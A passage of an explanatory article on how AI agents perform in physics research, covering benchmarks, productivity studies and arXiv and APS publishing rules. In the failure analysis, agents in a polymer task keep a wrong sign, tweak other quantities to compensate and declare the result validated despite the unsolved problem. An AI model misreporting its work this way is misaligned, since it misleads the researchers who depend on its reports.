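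No agent solved the problem of finding a differential equation that would produce a given curve. The intended equation contains fractional derivatives, which generalise ordinary rates of change, and a term that depends on the curve's earlier values. This stretches the meaning of "differential equation", but the authors kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to question the description they started with. In a separate chat, Astra guessed both the fractional derivatives and the dependence on earlier values but did not find the right numbers.

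### FrontierPhysics and whole research projects

In November, You, Ke and colleagues (2026) presented *FrontierPhysics*, which gives an agent something closer to a complete project. Its 56 tasks come from 42 physicists, who based them on their own research. The team rejected most of the 182 proposals it received. The original projects had taken more than 8,000 hours in total, or over 140 hours each on average. Eighteen had led to published papers, four of them in *Nature*.

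The agent receives instructions like those a supervisor might give at the start of a project. It has to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and check it, then hand in its numerical results and a scientific paper. A program compares the numbers with the correct ones. A second AI agent reads the paper and the record of the work, and marks them against criteria written by the physicist who set the task. Some criteria are essential. For each of the others, the attempt earns *s* = 0, 1 or 2 points, with a weight *w* for its importance:

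score = 100 × (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) / (2*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ + …)

An attempt with a wrong number or a failed essential criterion scores zero, so good writing cannot make up for a wrong result.

The team tested 22 models, some at two levels of effort, for a total of 26 configurations. Each configuration had 168 attempts, three per task, with a limit of ten hours per attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 attempts (27.4 per cent). GPT-6 Astra passed 39 (23.2 per cent).

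Opus was also inconsistent. It passed 25 of the 56 tasks at least once, but passed only 8 all three times. A physicist using it on a new problem would have no answer key to show which attempt to trust.

Opus got the numbers wrong in 91 of its attempts. In another 31, the numbers were right but the attempt failed an essential criterion. Poor writing was not the main reason for failure.

### A row of atoms

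In one task, a laser shines on a row of strontium atoms. The laser can put an atom into a highly excited "Rydberg" state, but it is hard to excite two neighbours at once. As the laser's frequency changes, the row switches from disorder to a pattern in which every second atom is excited. The agent has to find the setting at which this happens in a very long row, using a simulated apparatus that holds at most three atoms.

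The agent therefore has to measure those atoms, build a model from the results and use it to simulate longer rows. In a short row the change is gradual, so the critical setting is not obvious. Physicists get around this by measuring how strong the pattern is in the middle of the row, σ, and adjusting it for the row's length *L*:

adjusted σ = σ / [sin(π/(*L* + 2))]^(1/8)

At the critical setting, this adjusted value is almost the same for every length. If the agent plots it for several lengths, the curves cross close to the right answer. The prompt instructs the agent to investigate how to find a critical point from short rows with free ends, but it does not include this formula.

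GPT-6 Astra failed all three of its attempts in the detailed review. It did not calibrate the apparatus, it made more measurements than a real experiment could, and it misunderstood the effect of the free ends. The reviewers found some faults in the grading of this task, but these faults did not change the result.

### Why the agents failed

The physicists who had set the tasks read the records of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, and a second group of physicists checked their judgements. They labelled 143 failures, often giving several reasons for one failure:

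| Reason | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Lack of rigorous thinking | 48 per cent |
| Lack of expert intuition | 34 per cent |
| Poor use of the literature | 27 per cent |
| Missed or misunderstood instructions | 26 per cent |

Mistakes in the physics were less common. In a typical lapse in rigour, the agents checked a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. In a cosmology task, they had to measure a characteristic distance in the arrangement of galaxies, but their program reported a precise distance even for data without this pattern. In a polymer task, they kept a wrong sign and adjusted other quantities to compensate. They then declared the result validated, although their appendix recorded the unsolved problem.

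Some of the missing intuition was practical. In a task about soldering circuit boards, the agents overlooked that too much solder can cause a short circuit. This fact was presumably in their training data, but they did not apply it.

The review also found that nine of the 168 attempts had failed because of faulty tasks or grading. Correcting them raised Astra's passes from 25 to 34. The team then repaired the tasks and repeated the affected runs before publishing the final scores. Since You and colleagues checked only Astra's attempts this closely, other models may have lost some passes unfairly. The official grader was an OpenAI model. When the team had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade a set of Claude's attempts, it passed eight that the OpenAI model had failed.

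The team graded the physicists' own papers or reports for 33 tasks. These scored 96 per cent on average, but those for three tasks failed an essential criterion. The benchmark has no pass rate for people who start a task from scratch under the same rules, which would probably be well below 100 per cent.

### Problems without a known answer

In *OpenProblemBench*, published in October 2026, Li, Hu and colleagues tested seven agents on 82 problems that they believed nobody had solved, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics. The oldest is Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Each agent submitted one solution per problem, with up to 12 hours and no internet access.

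The problems had no answer key, so four LLMs judged every submission. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 14.0 per cent, while the other agents averaged between 2.4 and 7.0 per cent. The judges counted 84 per cent of Astra's submissions as a solution or substantial progress.

One solved problem goes back to Linus Pauling's work on ice. Each oxygen atom in ice has four neighbours, and the hydrogen atom between each pair can sit closer to one or the other. With *N* oxygen atoms there are 2*N* hydrogen atoms, and so 2²ᴺ arrangements. But exactly two hydrogens must be close to each oxygen, which allows only 6 of the 16 possibilities around it. Pauling treated the oxygen atoms as independent and estimated the number of allowed arrangements as

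2²ᴺ × (6/16)ᴺ = (3/2)ᴺ

The open question was whether the error in this type of estimate disappears as each atom gets more neighbours, however large the network is. Qwen3.8-Max proved that it does, but only when the size of the network was tied to the number of neighbours. Kimi-K3 reduced one family of cases to a step it could not prove. Astra found a limit on the error that did not depend on the size of the network, and all four judges accepted its proof.

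The judges agreed less often on other problems. Two credited Astra with 9 solutions, a third with 13, and the fourth, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also from OpenAI, with 15. All four ranked Astra first. LLMs can miss the same mistake, as three of them did in Schwartz's project, so these scores are less certain than those on TheoPhysEval. But even 9 solutions would be impressive for an agent working alone on problems that experts had left open.

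### Why the scores are so different

The five models in the TheoPhysEval study also took the FrontierPhysics test, so the gap is not due to a different choice of models. The table gives percentages, with a dash where a study did not include the model:

| Model | TheoPhysEval, with web access | FrontierPhysics, numbers right | FrontierPhysics, passed | OpenProblemBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98 | 39 | 23 | 14 |
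| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92 | 46 | 27 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68 | 8 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 42 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The main difference is how much a person had already decided. The prompt for the black hole problem specifies which surfaces to compare and which quantity to calculate. In the task about the row of atoms, the agent has to decide which approximations are good enough, how to use the apparatus and when to believe the result. A wrong decision may not produce an obvious error, but it will make everything after it wrong too.

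Chandra and colleagues similarly write that physicists construct a theory, ask the right questions of it and turn those questions into calculations, so a problem with a checkable answer appears only late in the process. They add that a good researcher who finds a problem too hard will look for an easier one that is just as interesting. The authors say current agents are not good at changing direction like this, but they base this on experience and did not measure it.

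Strict grading explains part of the gap. If an agent must meet *n* independent requirements to pass a task, and meets each with probability *p*, it passes with probability *p*ⁿ. With ten requirements and *p* = 0.88, that is 28 per cent, about what Opus achieved. An agent can therefore have a low pass rate even if most of its work is right, but a paper with one serious error is still wrong, and someone has to find the error.

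AI researchers have noticed the same divide in their field. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents can now make progress where success is easy to verify, but much research is more open-ended. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* proposes giving an agent the main question of an unpublished paper and having its authors grade the result. This method would suit physics too, because an author could recognise a good approach that an answer key did not include.

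None of the three papers tested Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The model leads Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* with 35.7 per cent; GPT-5 scored about 5 per cent in 2025. Fable's score is far below Astra's on TheoPhysEval, although Chandra and colleagues thought their own problems were more advanced on average. This is probably partly because Artificial Analysis ran the models without an agent's tools. Mistakes in the benchmark may also have contributed, since recent studies have found inaccurate grading in several physics tests. CritPt's makers have released a revised version.

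### The claims made in Denver

Schwartz said in Denver that solving a problem will be almost automatic once someone specifies it clearly. TheoPhysEval proved him right within seven months for calculations that take an expert about a day. In the same session, Schram predicted that agents would take over whole research projects. Agents can now attempt a whole project, but even the best passed only about a quarter of their attempts in FrontierPhysics.

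In his March essay, Schwartz wrote that the successes of fully automated systems seemed "a bit forced", because people ran hundreds or thousands of trials and called the best one interesting. He thought end-to-end science was not far off, but doubted that models could skip the stages a graduate student goes through. The FrontierPhysics results support this doubt, since the agents mostly lacked habits that students learn from supervisors, such as calibrating equipment and testing a program on awkward cases.

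Ginsberg's claim that only physicists ask good questions remains largely untested, because all three benchmarks supplied the questions. Chandra and colleagues report that agents asked for new problems focused on details that a human might find uninteresting. This supports Ginsberg, but it is an impression that they did not measure. OpenProblemBench adds to the evidence against his other claim, about consensus answers, because its problems had no accepted answer.

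FrontierPhysics shows that a good deal of skilled work lies between choosing a question and doing the calculation. The Denver panel spoke mostly about taste, as if everything else would soon be automated. The intermediate work may be easier to automate than taste, because a program can often check whether the final numbers are right. Three successive versions of OpenAI's Sol model passed 7, 14 and 20 per cent of their attempts. If this improvement continues, models may reach postdoctoral level in this part of the job only a little later than Schwartz's forecast of around March 2027.

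### How theorists were using AI by November

Raju slept badly for a couple of nights after he learned of Astra's score. He told Kagan-Kans he felt astonished, excited and afraid. He does not plan a second version of the benchmark, because he thinks AI has reached the limit of the well-defined calculations people can do.

Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, had written one of the wrong answers that Astra corrected. He now has it check one of his old papers each day, and it returns comments on almost every one. He also keeps AI agents working around the clock.

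Karch has a free high-tier ChatGPT subscription from OpenAI, which gives him a reason to think well of the company and lets him experiment without worrying about the cost. The subscription does not cast doubt on the error in his benchmark answer, which he had no motive to invent.

Juan Maldacena, a leading quantum gravity theorist, thanked OpenAI's models in two 2026 papers. He uses AI for some calculations and literature searches, and says more and more physicists find it helpful with calculations that might once have been too long. Edward Witten has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Schwartz uses agents even more heavily than Karch. When Kagan-Kans interviewed him in October, Schwartz had to stop and count his agents.

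Most of this is the kind of work that TheoPhysEval measures, and the physicists can judge the results themselves. The same is true of the Turkish thesis that Claude redid in ten hours, since its author had already worked out what to calculate and knew the right answer. Some researchers are also using LLMs to improve their methods. *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations* (Wehlen, 2026) describes how algorithms proposed by LLMs made calculations of scattering amplitudes more efficient.

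Chandra and colleagues worry about who will be able to afford such help. Theoretical physics has always needed less money than experimental physics, which has made it easier for people at poorer institutions to compete. The 50 problems in TheoPhysEval were cheap, but larger projects cost more. An attempt at a FrontierPhysics task with Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $27 on average. Only about a quarter of the attempts passed, so each success cost nearly $100, not counting the time an expert would need to check which ones had succeeded.

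## By late 2026: more papers, and the rules for publishing them

Raju, Karch and Schwartz each described their own work. To find out whether AI has made scientists in general more productive, researchers have to compare many scientists. Several of the largest studies use the number of papers as their measure because it is easy to count.

Submissions to arXiv, where most physicists post their work before peer review, rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. They grew by about 10 per cent a year up to 2024 and by about 40 per cent a year after that. Repositories are also receiving more submissions per author, so new authors alone cannot explain the increase.

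These totals cover every subject on arXiv, including mathematics and computer science. The biologist Avasthi (2026) points out that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the last two years. The other categories together must therefore have grown more slowly than the total, and physics may have grown much more slowly than 40 per cent a year.

### Authors who write with LLMs

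*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked at individual authors. The team, which included arXiv's founder, the physicist Paul Ginsparg, collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. Of these, 1.2 million came from arXiv and the rest from servers for biology and the social sciences.

To find out who was using LLMs, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. They classified a later abstract as LLM-assisted if its wording was close enough to that of the rewrites, and counted its authors as adopters from then on. They compared each adopter's submission rate before and after that date with the rate of similar authors who had not adopted LLMs. They left out the core fields of AI research, which were growing quickly anyway.

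On arXiv, AI adoption was associated with a 36.2 per cent increase in output. The increase was 43.0 per cent for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, and 23.7 per cent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, so much of the benefit probably came from help with writing in English.

This is far from Schwartz's factor of ten, but he had Claude do the calculations as well as the writing. The study ends before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and few authors could have handed a whole calculation to an AI by then.

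The 36 per cent is also only a correlation. Scientists who were about to have a productive year may have been the ones who tried an LLM. The method also dates adoption from a paper, so every adopter has at least one paper in the month of adoption. People who write more papers are more likely to be detected as adopters. These problems would make the effect look too large. Authors who heavily edit an LLM's text count as non-adopters, which would make the effect look too small. The association stayed positive when the team varied the method, but they say the study does not establish cause.

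They also asked whether the extra papers were any good. They measured how hard each abstract was to read with the Flesch formula:

reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A low score means long sentences and long words. As a rough sign of quality, they checked whether each preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Preprints with harder-to-read abstracts were more likely to have been published if the abstract showed no signs of an LLM, but less likely if it was LLM-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

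Sophisticated prose used to be weak evidence of careful work, but in an LLM-assisted paper it is now slight evidence against it. This does not mean that LLM-assisted papers are worse on average. Referees and editors with too many papers to read have, however, lost a useful way to screen them quickly.

### More papers on fewer topics

A much larger study covers 41.3 million papers in physics and five other sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, used a language model to pick out the research that had used AI. They compared its choices with experts' labels and gave it an F1 score of 0.875, where

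F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of the papers it picked that had used AI, and *R* is the share of all the papers that had used AI that it picked. If the two were equal, about one in eight of the papers it picked had not used AI, and it missed about one in eight of those that had.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received about five times as many citations and reached leading positions sooner. But the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.6 per cent with AI, and their engagement with one another's work fell by 22 per cent. The University of Chicago, where one of the study's authors works, describes the result as "lonely crowds": many papers address a popular topic, but they are less connected to one another than papers on other topics are.

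The threefold difference is weak evidence of what an LLM would do for a theorist. Zhao (2026) explains in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* that the study counts any type of AI, going back to early machine learning. For most of the period, a typical AI user in physics would have trained neural networks to sort particle collisions. Such physicists often belong to large collaborations that would publish many papers with or without AI. This result, too, is a correlation, and ambitious scientists with good equipment may be the first to take up new methods.

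The narrowing is easier to explain. Machine learning needs a lot of data, so it draws researchers to questions for which data already exist. The University of Chicago's account recommends rewarding work in areas with little data. LLMs may not have the same effect, because they don't need a data set for each problem. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted LLMs were 11.9 per cent more likely to cite books, and that the works they cited were four or five months newer on average and no more famous. But physicists can cite a wider range of work and still study the same problems as everyone else.

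### How far people misjudge their own speed

Only a randomised trial can show clearly that AI caused a change in speed. The best-known one involved programmers and was run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers list 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI.

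Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected it to cut the time per task by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economists and AI experts had predicted a cut of nearly 40 per cent.

The developers overestimated their speed-up by a factor of about 1.5 (119 divided by 80). If Schwartz overestimated his by the same factor, his tenfold speed-up was really between six and seven times, which is still large. His error could be larger or smaller, since he was doing different work with a much better model, and he knew that the paper had taken him two weeks.

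METR began a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 others. Tasks now took 18 per cent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 per cent less for the new ones, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back certain tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without, because the coin toss might have required doing them without it. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than measured.

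Because a fair trial had become so difficult, METR (2026) instead surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, about their gains from AI in early 2026. The median answer was that AI made them three times faster, the same as Bernstein's informal estimate for himself. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times. The two answers can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, even though the project doesn't need one.

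Seven people reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could check public work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The survey is weak evidence about averages because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. But the difference between speed and value applies directly to Schwartz, who measured speed.

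### More code than software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of a gain in coding speed reaches the finished product. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. The first completes a line as the programmer types, the second is an agent that works alongside the programmer, and the third is an agent that works alone. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

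The table shows output after adopting all three, with 1 as the level before:

| Measure of output | Level after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues put this down to the human work at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimated how well extra output from one stage can make up for a lack of human effort in the next. If the two have equal weight, their estimate corresponds to

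output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the material that arrives from the earlier stage and *H* is the human effort. Both start at 1. Doubling *A* raises the output by 21 per cent, and even an unlimited supply raises it by only 26 per cent. Amdahl's law is more generous, with a ceiling of a factor of two when AI speeds up half the work, because it assumes that people spend the time they save on the other half. Here human effort stays the same.

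The number of new apps generally rose across four app stores, although it changed little in one. Total use of new apps in the apps' first three months did not rise in any of the four stores. Either many of the new apps were poor, or users had no time to find them.

Although the study is observational, it is better evidence of causation than the studies of papers are. Adopters and non-adopters followed the same trend before adoption, the method gave sensible results when the team applied it to coding tools without AI, and the estimate for the earliest tool agreed with a field experiment. The numbers may not apply to physics, but a physics paper also passes through several stages, from calculation and checking to refereeing and reading, and faster calculation does not give colleagues more time to read the results.

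### The strain on referees

Peer review is mostly unpaid work by other scientists, so its capacity depends on their spare time. If every paper has two authors and needs two referees, a scientist who publishes one paper a year has to referee one a year to keep the system in balance. If everyone's output doubles, each scientist has to referee two, and the papers are harder to judge because good prose no longer helps referees recognize good work.

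Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on an author's reputation and university. That would take away some of the benefit of LLMs, which have made it easier for non-native English speakers to publish. They suggest using AI agents to check methods and claims. Thais and colleagues are warier. They fear that peer review might collapse under the number of papers, but also that letting AI do the reviewing would threaten the diversity of science, because many referees using the same few models could end up with the same preferences and blind spots. Hsu's paper shows that both human and AI review can fail, since neither the journal's referees nor the three models that Oppenheim tried found its main flaw unaided.

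A referee who uses AI may also breach confidentiality, because a manuscript under review contains unpublished work. Most scientific publishers, including the APS, ask referees not to upload manuscripts to outside AI tools. Editors can rarely tell whether a referee has done so.

### Why an LLM cannot be an author

arXiv does not send papers to referees. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is a genuine piece of research and belongs in its category. Since early 2023, its rules have allowed authors to use LLMs and asked them to report significant use, but authors may not list an LLM as one of their number. By signing a paper, each author accepts responsibility for all of it, however it came about. An LLM cannot do this. It cannot answer a complaint, withdraw a paper or suffer any consequences for a false result. Journals generally have the same rule for the same reason.

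Schwartz complied by naming Claude as a research assistant and taking full responsibility for the content. This settles who answers for mistakes but not who deserves credit. According to the paper, Claude did all the calculations, which in most fields of theoretical physics would make a person an author. Hsu's paper also has a human author who accepts responsibility, but it does not disclose that GPT-5 supplied the main idea.

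### arXiv's rules from October 2025

The first of arXiv's recent restrictions applied to computer science, not physics. In October 2025, arXiv began requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere before it would post them. A review article summarises other people's research, and a position paper argues for an opinion. Neither needs new results, so an LLM can produce one quickly. The Decoder reported that arXiv said many of the reviews it received were little more than an "annotated bibliography". According to 404 Media, arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

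In January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting an academic email address as sufficient proof that a new author was a serious researcher. New authors now need an endorsement from an established author. This makes it harder to flood the site from new accounts, but it also hinders honest beginners who know nobody in the field.

In May arXiv announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit LLM output without checking it. Thomas Dietterich, who then chaired its computer science section, said that evidence of such carelessness means "we can't trust anything in" the paper. The evidence must be "incontrovertible", such as a reference to a nonexistent paper or a leftover LLM instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. arXiv uses a detection program to look for suspect papers, and readers can report others.

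Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, explained the details to CERN Courier (2026). After the year is over, some authors must have work accepted by a reputable journal or conference, typically three times, before arXiv treats them normally again. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be on the paper. When the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted it. Unauthorized posting is a problem in particle physics. Sigurðsson said that members had posted papers without their collaboration's approval, and that outsiders had added a collaboration's name without telling it.

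Experts on research integrity welcomed the suspension but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on so many papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The suspension also catches only failures that are easy to prove, such as an invented reference, and can miss a wrong formula in convincing prose. A moderator would have had no obvious reason to suspect the adjusted curves in Claude's third-day draft for Schwartz. As models stop inventing references, the rule will catch fewer papers, whether or not the physics in them improves. Sigurðsson said that tools for spotting AI text also quickly become outdated, so most of the effort goes into testing and installing new ones.

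### Two papers a month

By September, the 40,363 submissions had produced almost 9,000 requests for help from arXiv's staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited everyone, in every subject, to two submissions a calendar month and three active ones at a time. Dietterich said that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result (Gault, 2026). Moderators could already restrict individual authors, but only case by case.

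The limit of 24 papers a year is far above what most physicists write. But it is close to the rate people had expected of Schwartz when they asked why he was not publishing a paper every two weeks, which would be 26 a year.

The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can easily exceed it by taking turns submitting, as telescoper (2026) notes on the astrophysics blog In the Dark. It may be more effective against one person who generates dozens of papers alone, the case Dietterich described.

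Avasthi objects to the principle. She argues that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the amount of time its volunteers can spare, even though a researcher who runs agents overnight can now get from one result to the next in days. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit, so a mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. She had Claude organise her complaints into a first draft, and said so at the top of her post.

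Her objection would be stronger if arXiv meant the limit to be permanent, but Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI. Without a limit, the people who submitted the most papers would take up most of the moderators' scarce time. But Avasthi is right that a quota treats 24 good papers and 24 empty ones alike. A test of quality would be fairer, but nobody has yet found one that is practical to apply to 40,000 papers a month.

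### Whether to publish what AI can do alone

The Kavli Institute discussion produced a more radical idea. Thais and colleagues describe a division of labour in which people do all the peer review, AI checks only the logic, and nobody publishes research that AI can do on its own. This would reduce the number of papers and stop rewarding people for research that AI did for them.

The group itself thought the idea might be too simple. Many physicists already use AI for parts of their research, so their own work can't be cleanly separated from what AI did. A result can also be useful to other people even if AI could have produced it alone.

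The benchmarks from autumn 2026 help show where the proposal makes sense. GPT-6 Astra solved TheoPhysEval's calculations for about $2.40 each. If any physicist can get a reliable answer for that price, a journal article about it adds little, and the answer might fit better in a database. On whole projects, however, only about a quarter of the best agent's attempts passed. Someone who has worked out which attempt was right and can explain why has something worth publishing, even if an agent did the rest.

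The line would also keep moving as models improved. A student might start a project that no model could do and find two years later that the work was no longer publishable. Authors would have a reason to hide their use of AI, which would undermine the rules on disclosure. An editor would have to run the best current models on every submission to find out what they could do, and a model that already had access to the paper's answer would make a poor test.

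Thais and colleagues also suggest separate journals, some that use AI reviewers and others that use only human reviewers. Readers could then decide how much they cared about a human understanding of the result. Authors would probably send their best work to the kind that employers regarded more highly, which at present would be the journals with only human reviewers.

### The town hall in Denver

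At the summit's AI town hall, Rachel Burley, who runs the APS's publications, said that AI could make authors, editors and referees more productive. She added that "having a human in the loop" and scientific rigour behind any AI output were critically important for the society and its journals. APS News gives no details of how the journals would ensure this.

The phrase "in the loop" covers both Schwartz, who spent 50 to 60 hours supervising and found a wrong formula, and an author who glances through a finished draft. The author bears the burden of a mistake either way, but only supervision like Schwartz's does much to prevent one. A journal could ask authors to state which results they had checked and how, so that referees could concentrate on the rest.

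Sarah Demers told the town hall that AI needs "the same rigor and skepticism that is our hallmark as physicists". Physicists did apply such scepticism to Hsu's paper, but they did so after a journal had published it, and only because a few specialists were interested enough to spend weeks on it, which is more attention than most papers ever receive.

### What the APS statement has to settle

Demers and her colleagues are drafting a policy statement, which the society expects to publish around spring 2027. She told Quanta Magazine that physicists agree most that anyone who signs a paper is responsible for what is in it. This is already arXiv's rule. Her reason is that physicists who publish results they cannot validate are "just adding noise to the system".

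They agree less about attribution. Demers considers crediting ideas part of the scientific method, because people need to trace a claim to its source to judge whether it is valid. An LLM makes giving credit difficult even for an honest author. The offline results on TheoPhysEval suggest that an LLM can reuse a method from a paper it has memorised, and the author using it might never find out whose method it was.

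A separate complaint is that companies train their models on other people's writing. Demers calls this outrageous, and other physicists worry about it too, but she is also very excited to be able to type a question and draw on every thinker who has written something. What she loses is partly conversation, because readers who get the ideas in her co-written book on physics and dance from a chatbot will not email her about them. The APS cannot decide how companies train their models, but it could ask authors to search for the earlier work behind an AI's suggestion and cite it.

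Physicists also disagree about how well they must understand a model before they use it. Demers says that some think it is acceptable not to know all the details, as long as there is a way to validate the output. Thais and colleagues point out that the answer already varies between fields. Physicists who use neural networks to solve the Schrödinger equation for many particles often want an accurate number more than a formula they can read. They also have a good check. For any state |ψ⟩ that a network proposes, the average energy obeys

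⟨ψ|*H*|ψ⟩ / ⟨ψ|ψ⟩ ≥ *E*₀

where *E*₀ is the lowest energy the system can have. Apart from errors in the computation, a network can therefore never make the energy look too low, and of two networks, the one with the lower result is closer to the true energy. Nobody needs to know how either of them arrived at its state.

When an LLM proposes a new condition for relativity to hold, as GPT-5 did for Hsu, the proposal has no such inequality. The user can validate the idea only by understanding the physics, and knowing more about the network's parameters would not help. If the APS statement focuses on how authors checked a result, it could cover both cases without requiring anyone to explain what happens inside the model.
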